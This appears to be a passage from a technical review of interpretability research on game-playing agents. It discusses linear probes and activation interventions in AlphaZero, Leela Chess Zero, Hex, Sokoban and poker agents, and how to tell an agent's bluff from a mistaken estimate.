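| Stockfish's score for threats, one side's minus the other's | Relatively low; peaks in an early block, then drops sharply |
| Stockfish's score for material imbalance | Peaks early; a linear probe can't recover it from the last block |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop | Low even at its peak |

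Most concepts were hard to decode until about 32,000 training steps. Later in training, probe scores rose over the network's first ten blocks and then levelled off. A second training run gave very similar results.

Information about threats is easiest to decode early in the network. Later blocks may use it to compute something else and then discard it, or they may re-encode it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last block would therefore suggest that AlphaZero barely represents the overall balance of threats. Other probing studies could have the same problem. Mohan's rummy probe, for example, read only the last layer before the outputs, so it could have missed information about the opponent's hand in an earlier layer.

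### Threats and correlated concepts

The probe for a checkmate threat comes closest to decoding something about the opponent. McGrath and colleagues take its accuracy as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead, including at the opponent's possible moves. But the probe's label doesn't measure the opponent's intent. It is "yes" whenever the opponent has a mating move available, even if the player to move is about to prevent it or the opponent would overlook it.

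The probe could also succeed by detecting something that tends to accompany a mate threat. Suppose an enemy queen stands close to the king in 70% of positions with a mate threat and 20% of positions without one. A probe that detected only the nearby queen would be right 75% of the time on balanced data, for a score of 0.5. Testing on new positions wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because the correlation holds there too.

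McGrath and colleagues themselves note that a probe can't distinguish a concept from a confounder, and that changing the board often can't separate the two either. For example, when a queen is pinned, it stands between its own king and an attacking piece. Moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so a researcher can't remove one threat without creating another. A partial remedy would be to score the probe on pairs of positions with the same material and similar king safety, only one of which contains a mate threat.

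Their choice of probe creates the opposite risk, of missing information that is there. AlphaZero's activations are laid out like the board, so the network might mark a capturable queen with an activation on the queen's own square. A sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where players most often lose their queens, and miss the rest. Concepts involving pawns were disproportionately hard to decode, and the researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty is part of the reason, because pawns are so numerous. The low score for threats could also arise because Stockfish and AlphaZero assign different values to the same threats.

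The researchers examined the largest 0.05% of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation. Among these, White could take Black's queen in all 12 positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe had probably picked up information that its labels lacked.

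They also looked for recurring patterns in the activations without using labels. One pattern matched the diagonal moves available to the opponent. Another, in the third block, seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Because the researchers found these patterns without labels, they add to the evidence that the network computes the opponent's options. But the researchers interpreted the patterns by looking at examples, and most of the patterns in later blocks remain unexplained.

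### Probes and behaviour in Hex

None of these results shows whether AlphaZero can act on what the probes decode. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both decoding and behaviour in Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. The study covered nine patterns that Hex players learn. In a *bridge*, for example, two pieces of the same colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the player can always connect the pieces.

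For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with or without it and trained linear probes on every layer of an AlphaZero network. As a control task, they shuffled the cells of every board in the same way. This preserves all the information on the board but separates cells that used to touch, which makes the patterns meaningless in Hex. For most patterns, the probes did clearly better on the real boards than on the shuffled ones.

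The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win.

Lovering and colleagues found that, across 21 checkpoints, the agent's behaviour began to improve before probe accuracy did, though both levelled off near the end of training. The agent can use a pattern before the network encodes it because of the search, which can find that only one reply avoids defeat even if the network doesn't recognise a bridge. The network then learns the pattern by imitating the search.

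A model-free agent has no search, so any knowledge it acts on must pass through its activations. If such an agent used a hidden fact before a probe could decode it, the encoding would probably be non-linear or the probe too weak. The size of the gap in Hex is also uncertain. The researchers counted a 5% rise over the baseline as the first improvement, but success rates and probe accuracies start from different baselines, and one measure may be more sensitive.

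In the Hex study, the correct move's score rose relative to the other moves before the agent began to choose it. This hints that the agent had partial knowledge it wasn't yet using in play, though the evidence comes from the network's outputs rather than its activations. For the bridge, this partial knowledge became usable about 60% of the way through training.

The agent never fully mastered *dead cells*, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. The final agent still wasted moves on them in about 25% of the tests, and probes decoded them less well than the helpful patterns. A wasted move doesn't matter once the result is settled, so the agent had little incentive to learn about these cells. This fits the finding of Lambrechts and colleagues that information irrelevant to reward fades from an agent's memory.

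Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether the agent misplays a bridge on the boards where the probe fails to detect one. They also note that an agent could pass all the tests for helpful patterns by following a more general rule, such as interrupting any chain that is about to win. The match between probes and behaviour is therefore only a correlation across training.

### Concepts that nobody has named

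All of these probes search for concepts that people have already labelled. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used AlphaZero's search to find concepts without human labels. They compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had rejected, and found the sparsest direction v for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. They kept directions whose example positions helped to train a weaker version of the network, and which were more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

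Four grandmasters then studied puzzles based on these directions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the version published in 2025, reports that they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 new puzzles afterwards. The study was small and had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The method also needs a search to supply the rejected lines, so it wouldn't work unchanged on a model-free agent.

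### The network's own later moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) combined a probe with causal interventions on Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. The study used only the engine's policy network, which chooses a move without search. This network is a transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change what it encodes about one square at a time.

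The researchers used chess puzzles in which only one move wins. Each solution includes at least the network's first move, the opponent's reply, and the network's follow-up. In one example, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. The results therefore apply to positions where calculation is especially useful, and may not hold in quieter ones.

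A simple probe identified the follow-up with 92% accuracy while the board still showed the starting position. To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but a small effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and, in one layer, replaced the activations for a single square with those from the changed position.

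In layer 10, doing this to the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares other than this one, the first move's destination and the square they had changed, the most sensitive square in each puzzle produced an average drop of only 0.55, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to 37%.

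The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Leela's transformer uses *attention heads* to move information between squares, and each head has 4,096 weights that control how much every square receives from every other. One head often carried information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the weight for that transfer to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. These interventions are good evidence that Leela's choice of first move depends on information about its own follow-up.

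Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still above that of a probe on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two lines. Disrupting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two. Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

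Look-ahead may also influence the activations without deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles where the network gives the correct move only a small residual probability. If that probability comes from look-ahead, disrupting the look-ahead should reduce it further. The paper argues that learned priors override look-ahead in these positions. If so, a researcher who examined only the moves could miss the look-ahead.

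### The opponent's reply

Jenner and colleagues found that disrupting the destination of the opponent's reply, which comes between Leela's first move and its follow-up, had no comparable effect. Cruz then grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and found no group in which a reply with its own destination had a significant direct effect on Leela's choice. Probes recovered some information about the replies, so Leela seems to encode them, but neither study shows that it uses this information.

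Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missing effect. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much representation. Or the test may have been unable to detect that Leela was using the reply, because disrupting its representation of the opponent's best defence wouldn't make the correct first move look any worse. A better test would use positions in which a tempting move fails because of a single reply. If Leela rejects the tempting move because it represents that reply, disrupting the representation should make Leela more likely to play the move.

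The decoding result also needs a stronger baseline. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. A probe that read only Leela's chosen move would therefore find the reply's destination 83% of the time. The landmark agents posed a similar problem because one agent's plan partly predicted what its teammates would do. Probes for replies should be scored on puzzles where the two squares differ, and compared with a probe that receives the first move.

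Even a perfect score would not show that Leela had modelled a particular opponent, because the label is the best reply in the puzzle's solution, whoever is playing. Leela could find that reply the way it finds its own moves, by calculating what is good for the side to move. OpenAI Five could likewise have used its own policy to forecast attacks by a copy of itself.

### What carries over to games with hidden information

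The method of McGrath and colleagues would transfer well to poker or Hanabi agents. Researchers could run the same recorded games through every checkpoint of an agent, probe every layer, and compare the scores with those from probes on the input history and on an untrained network. Plotting the scores by stage of the game would also help, because a fact that can't be decoded on the first turn may be easy to infer by the tenth.

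Researchers have to treat correlated concepts differently when information is hidden. A chess probe that detects a nearby queen instead of a mate threat has found the wrong thing, since the threat can be computed from the board. In rummy, an agent that can't see the opponent's 6 of hearts can only infer it from correlated facts, such as the opponent having picked up the 7. The researcher has to check whether the activations combine these clues better than a simple baseline does, and how close the result comes to the exact posterior, because removing every correlate would also remove the evidence for the inference.

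The chess results don't establish that reward alone teaches an agent to infer hidden facts. AlphaZero's network learned from the output of a search, and Leela is the same kind of engine. A chess player can also choose well by assuming the opponent will make the best reply, so the agents in these studies didn't need to know the opponent's habits, which the posterior in Kuhn poker depends on.

Interventions are also harder to set up when cards are hidden. Jenner and colleagues changed a piece on the board, which changed Leela's activations. If a researcher changes only an opponent's hidden card and leaves the agent's observations alone, the activations don't change, so there are no different activations to swap in. The researcher has to change the evidence instead, for example by replacing the opponent's bet with a check. But that also changes the size of the pot and the actions available to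 the agent, either of which could alter its decision without changing what it infers about the card.

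## Does the agent use what the probe finds, and can probing tell a bluff from a mistake?

To test whether a poker agent uses its estimate of a hidden card, researchers can change the estimate inside the network while keeping the cards and betting the same. In this kind of *causal intervention*, they shift the activations along a direction a probe has found and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match the new estimate. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a puzzle-solving agent and could usually make it carry out a different plan.

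There is much less evidence on whether agents use what they represent about other players. A brief search found few interventions on these representations, and none that changed a reinforcement-learning agent's decoded estimate of an opponent's cards or position. Without such interventions, it is hard to tell whether an agent that bets a weak hand is bluffing, has misjudged the situation, or has no estimate of it.

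### Why decodable information may be idle

An agent can carry accurate information that never affects what it does. This is easiest to see when the last step from the activations to the action scores is linear:

scores = U z + c

The action scores are Uz + c, where z is the activations, c is a list of constants, and each row of U holds the weights for one action. Adding a vector v to the activations changes the scores by Uv. If Uv is zero, the scores stay the same, even if v is the direction a probe uses to read the opponent's card. The card information might be left over from an earlier computation, or only the value estimate might depend on it. A recurrent agent might also need it at a later step, so researchers should follow the agent's behaviour for several moves after the change.

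A logistic probe also shows how large the shift should be. Its log-odds are w · z + b, so adding Δ · w / |w|² to the activations raises the decoded log-odds by Δ. Suppose a Kuhn poker agent holds the queen and faces a bet. Calling costs one chip and can win three, so it is profitable if the chance that the bettor holds the jack is above 1/4, which is the chance at equilibrium. Raising the decoded chance from 1/4 to 1/2 takes a shift of log 3, or 1.10. If the agent uses the estimate, it should then call more often, and shifts of the same length in random directions should have much less effect. Without that comparison, damage to the network might explain the change in behaviour.

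Even an accurate probe can give the wrong direction for shifting an agent's activations. Suppose one activation equals h + n and another equals n, where h is the hidden fact and n is something unrelated. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). During play, however, a change in h changes only the first activation. A policy that depends only on the second activation doesn't respond to h, but a shift along (1, −1) still changes its action. A policy that adds the two activations does respond to h, but the same shift doesn't affect it because the changes cancel. Researchers can reduce this risk by also trying the average difference in activations between moments when the fact is true and otherwise similar moments when it is false.

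### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied a model-free agent with three recurrent layers, which update three times before every move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 activations for every square.

The researchers probed these activations for two facts about each square: from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. They labelled the squares using what the agent went on to do. A probe for a single square had only 160 weights, but it far outperformed the same kind of probe on the raw observation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate with each update,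 even though nothing on the board changed.

For the intervention, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route to the same goal. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each figure in the table covers 200 levels (25 designs, rotated and reflected) and averages over five probes.

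| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the probe vectors, and they worked surprisingly often. For the agent's own path in layer 3, the five random sets succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have succeeded in roughly 70% or more. Random vectors probably worked this often because each level has only two sensible routes, so almost anything that turns the agent away from the short one may send it along the long one. The box result in layer 3 is more convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

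In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the intervention also changed the decoded plan to the long route, which suggests that the added vectors altered behaviour by altering the plan. Together with the success rates, this is good evidence that a model-free agent can use what a linear probe finds. But the whole Sokoban board is visible, there is no opponent, and the decoded facts concern the agent's own future moves. An agent may have much less use for an estimate of someone else's cards than for its own plan.

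### Interventions on what agents represent about each other

The most relevant experiment on reinforcement-learning agents comes from *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), which recorded the brain activity of pairs of interacting mice and then trained pairs of artificial agents for comparison. One agent, the explorer, earned rewards for visiting new tiles. The other, the chaser, also earned rewards for colliding with the explorer and keeping it in view. Each agent saw only part of the arena and had its own recurrent network of 256 units.

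Classifiers trained on an agent's recurrent state predicted better than chance whether its partner was approaching or escaping, but only if the agent had been trained with rewards for interaction. The researchers then looked for *shared dimensions*, pairs of directions, one in each network, along which activity rises and falls together. Agents trained without the interaction rewards had almost none, even with the same view of their partner.

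To test whether the chaser used its shared dimensions, they removed the top ten before the network computed its action:

z′ = z − V Vᵀ z

The columns of V are the ten directions, which are orthogonal and have unit length. Removing these directions from the activations made the chaser collide with the explorer less often, keep it in view less of the time and stay further away. Removing a similar amount of random variation had no significant effect.

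This shows that the chaser's pursuit depended on those ten dimensions, but not that the chaser used an estimate of where the explorer was or what it would do. Zhang and colleagues chose the dimensions because they varied together across the two networks, and during a chase the chaser's own movements also vary with the explorer's. The random control matched the amount of variation removed but not its influence on the action. Only four directions in the recurrent state feed the chaser's action scores, and the shared dimensions may overlap with these more than random ones do. Removing dimensions also tests only the general prediction that pursuit will get worse. A more specific test would use a probe for the explorer's position while it is out of view, shift the decoded position to the left, and check whether the chaser turns left.

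In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to coordinate their actions within a short time window. Successful agents learned to wait when their partner was far away, and their recurrent networks carried more information about the partner. Disrupting units that encoded the decisions "hold" and "proceed" impaired cooperation. But these units encode what the agent is about to do, so the result provides little evidence about whether the agent uses its information about the partner.

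Changing an agent's behaviour by editing its activations doesn't show what the edited direction represents. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) starts from a desired behaviour and searches for a small change to the activations that produces it, in settings that include chess and simulated football. A direction chosen this way will change behaviour whatever it represents, and the football experiments don't infer an explicit model of the opponent. Probe directions provide a stronger test because researchers fit them to a hidden fact rather than to the agent's actions.

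Sobotka and colleagues intervened on language models' estimates of hidden facts in a game. Steering activations towards particular beliefs changed the models' actions only weakly. Stating beliefs in the prompt had more effect, but neither method consistently improved payoffs. The researchers also calculated that acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, so the models seem to have left much of this information unused. However, the probes were trained on the true answers, so they may have produced better estimates than the models themselves could use. The steering directions may also not have been the ones the models relied on.

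A similar test would be straightforward in rummy, because Mohan's probe has a separate direction for each card. Shifting the activations towards "the opponent holds the 6 and 7 of hearts" should make the agent less willing to discard the 5 or 8 of hearts, either of which would complete a run, but hardly change its willingness to discard the 5 or 8 of clubs. If its willingness fell equally for both suits, the shift would have altered something more general than the estimate of the opponent's hand.

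### What makes a bet with a jack a bluff?

Agents trained by reinforcement learning have long bet weak hands. Hurwitz and Marwala (2007), in *Learning to Bluff*, reported that card-playing networks learned, unprompted, to bluff and to call each other's bluffs. They described bluffing as a way to maximise returns rather than an illogical act. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, counted bluffs in 100,000 games between a deep Q-network and a program based on game theory. Their simpler detector counts any raise with no pair and a private card below 10. A stricter one counts a raise only if the hand is clearly weaker than those the agent usually raises with and the raise earns more than checking or calling.

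Both agents bluffed by these definitions, but neither detector uses the activations. If an agent raises with a 9 because it has overestimated its chances, the simple detector still counts the raise as a bluff. The stricter detector excludes unprofitable raises, but a wrong estimate can also lead to a profitable raise.

Kuhn poker makes it possible to say exactly what an estimate would have to contain. Suppose player 1 checks and player 2 holds the jack. Player 2 can check too and lose one chip, since the jack is the lowest card. Or player 2 can bet, winning one chip if player 1 folds and losing two if player 1 calls. If the chance of a fold is f, betting is worth

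f − 2(1 − f) = 3f − 2

chips on average, which beats the certain loss of one chip when f is above 1/3.

The chance of a fold, f, depends on player 1's card and on how player 1 interprets the bet. Suppose player 1 checks every queen but only half of its kings, so that after a check it holds the queen with probability 2/3. If it never folds the king and folds the queen 60% of the time, f is 0.4 and the bet makes money, but if it folds the queen only 40% of the time, f is about 0.27 and the bet loses money.

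There are three possible accounts of an agent that bets the jack here:

- **Bluff.** Its activations carry a sound estimate that player 1 has the better card but is likely enough to fold. The agent makes the bet it would make with a king, although its estimate says that it would lose if player 1 called.
- **Mistake.** Its activations carry a wrong estimate, such as a 60% chance that player 1 will fold a queen when the true chance is 20%. In larger games, the error may also be about whose hand is better.
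- **No estimate.** The network maps "jack, after a check" to a certain probability of betting, without representing player 1's card or likely response.

To choose between these accounts, it would be useful to probe for player 1's card and for what player 1 is likely to infer from a bet. Decoding "jack" from the activations wouldn't help, because the agent's own card is in its input.

The second target is easy to define for a scripted opponent. Suppose player 1 assumes that player 2 bets every king and a fraction b of its jacks. When player 1 holds the queen, the chance that a bet comes from the jack is b/(1 + b). Calling is profitable if that chance is above 1/4, which means b is above 1/3. A researcher could program player 1 to update its estimate of b whenever it sees player 2's card at the end of a hand, then train a probe to predict that estimate. An agent that represents the opponent's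 inference should bet fewer jacks once player 1 has caught it bluffing often enough.

This requires an agent that remembers earlier hands, and opponents that differ both in how often they check kings and in how often they fold queens. Otherwise, the estimates never vary for a given card and betting history, and the probe has nothing to detect.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what a probe and an intervention should find under each account. The intervention shifts the activations towards "player 1 will call".

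| Account | Decoded estimates when the agent bets a jack | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Close to the exact posterior, with a fold likely enough to justify the bet | Betting a jack becomes less attractive, and betting a king more attractive |
| Mistake | Wrong in a way that favours the bet | Same as for a bluff |
| No estimate | Possibly accurate, but no better than a probe on the history can achieve | No more specific than the effect of a random direction |

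The most informative prediction is that the shift will have opposite effects on betting jacks and betting kings. Raising the chance of a call by 0.1 lowers the value of betting a jack by 0.3 chips but raises the value of betting a king by 0.1. A direction that only makes the agent more cautious would lower its tendency to bet both. The researcher should compare action scores as well as actual bets, because an agent that already bets every king can't bet them more often. The shift also has to come before a non-linear layer, because if only a linear step remained, the added vector would change the score for betting by the same amount whatever card the agent held.

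Interventions can't distinguish a bluff from a mistake, because the agent uses an estimate in both cases. The two differ in whether the estimate is right, which an ordinary probe can hide. Suppose the agent's log-odds for a fold are always 1 too high. A probe trained on what opponents did will learn a constant term that subtracts the extra 1, so its predictions will be correct. The researcher would then conclude that the agent's estimate was sound and call a mistaken bet a bluff.

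One remedy is to train the probe on opponents whose responses the agent has had ample opportunity to learn, then apply it without retraining to an opponent who checks the same hands but almost never folds. If the decoded chance of a fold stays high and the agent keeps betting jacks, a mistake is the better explanation. If the decoded chance falls and the agent still bets, its bets don't follow from that estimate. The test assumes that the probe reads the network the same way for both opponents, which an intervention in each setting could check.

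No probe can show why an agent bet the jack in one hand and checked it in the next. At equilibrium, player 2 bets the jack after a check one time in three. The network outputs that probability and a random draw decides the action, so the activations can be identical in both hands. One can therefore classify the agent's tendency to bet in that situation as a bluff or a mistake, rather than any single bet.

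### A strategy stored as a table

The most serious objection to this approach is that an agent can bluff perfectly without any estimate in its activations of what the opponent holds or infers. Player 2 in Kuhn poker faces only six situations, since it holds one of three cards and player 1 has either checked or bet. At equilibrium, it bets the jack after a check one time in three, calls a bet with the queen one time in three, and always does the same thing in each of the other four situations. A list of six probabilities therefore contains the whole strategy, including the correct bluffing rate, with no estimate of the opponent's cards or beliefs.

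The game-theoretic program in the bluffing study is a real example. It used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which tracks during training how much better every other action would have done at each decision point, then plays an average of the strategies it has tried. The finished player is in effect a table of decision points and action probabilities, but it attempted more bluffs than the neural network, and a similar share of them succeeded. The program averaged over the hands an opponent might hold only while calculating the table, and does not do so while playing from it.

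The usual reply is that a table has no entry for a situation that never came up in training. Začiragić and colleagues note that storing a value for every state and action soon becomes infeasible in complex environments, whereas a network can generalise to states it has not seen. In the Kuhn poker experiment, a researcher could leave some combinations of habits out of training, such as opponents who check most of their kings and fold most of their queens. An agent that estimates the two habits separately could combine them correctly when it first meets such an opponent, but one that had only memorised a response to each familiar type would have no basis for responding correctly.

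The reply is persuasive for games such as rummy, where an agent can encounter only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. But success in new situations doesn't establish that the agent has an estimate, because a network can also produce sensible actions by interpolating between those it learned for similar histories.

The evidence would be more convincing if the same estimate governed several decisions. Player 1's habit of checking kings affects whether player 2 should bet a jack after a check. It also affects whether player 2 should call a bet with a queen, because it changes how likely the bet is to come from a king. If shifting the agent's activations along one direction changed both decisions by about the right amounts, including against opponents left out of training, a table of separate responses would be a poor explanation. In ordinary Kuhn poker against a single fixed opponent,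 such a table remains a possible explanation because there are no new situations to test.

An agent's behaviour under changed conditions can sometimes substitute for evidence from its activations. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome after another action would make that action just as good for it. By this definition, an agent that bets a jack intends player 1 to fold, because checking would win the same chip if it also made player 1 fold. One could change the rules in this way and see whether the agent stops betting jacks.

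Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural definition agrees with one based on the agent's beliefs only under strong assumptions. The agent must keep choosing the best action when conditions change, and must change its behaviour only when it gains from the change. A frozen poker network that had never encountered the new rule would probably keep betting, whether it stored a table or an estimate. Even an agent that passed the test might be wrong about how often player 1 folds, because it can intend an outcome and still misjudge its probability.

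### Moving against an opponent's predictions in InfoChess

*InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) studies a game about hiding information. Two players move chess pieces, without captures, on a board where each sees only some of the squares. On every turn, each player spreads probability over the squares where the opponent's king might be, and earns the probability placed on the correct square as its score. A trained agent beat all of Murphy's scripted agents. Late in the game, its opponents saw things that their belief model had rated unlikely, and Murphy suggests that the agent makes moves that go against the model's predictions.

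The evidence is a rise in the belief model's cross-entropy for what the player saw next. Cross-entropy can rise because the king has become less predictable or because the model's predictions have become less accurate. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that the king will stay hidden and a 20% chance that it will appear on a particular square. If those chances are right, the cross-entropy is 0.72 bits. If the true chances are 50% each, it is 1.32 bits. A model that knew the true chances would still score 1 bit in the second case, so 0.28 bits of the increase come from the king being less predictable and 0.32 from the model being wrong. Moving against the predictions would increase the part due to the model's errors.

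The model could also be wrong because the play is unfamiliar. It learned from 10,000 games between two scripted agents that both moved their kings at random. It may therefore be wrong about any king that moves with a purpose, even one whose moves have nothing to do with what the opponent expects.

The agent's training makes Murphy's suggestion more plausible. Its reward on each turn was its own score minus its opponent's. In 65% of its training games, counting self-play, the opponent used this same belief model to guess where the king was. Training therefore rewarded the agent for moving its king to squares that the model rated as unlikely. But, as with the jack, an agent could learn such moves as habits suited to one fixed model, without representing what its current opponent believes.

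To narrow the possibilities further, a researcher could change the opponent's belief model so that it expects kings to move to different squares and chooses its piece moves accordingly, then observe whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent began to avoid those squares after watching the opponent's moves, its choices would have to depend on evidence about this opponent's beliefs. If it kept to its old pattern, fixed habits would be the simpler explanation.

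Finding out what the agent represents would still require looking inside it. The agent makes its decisions with a small scoring network on top of a frozen one. The frozen network had already been trained on the true positions to predict where the opponent's king is and which squares the opponent can see, so a probe there might recover what it learned from those labels. A better test would be to probe the scoring network for the probability that the opponent assigns to each square, shift that estimate for one square, and check whether the agent becomes less willing to move its king there.
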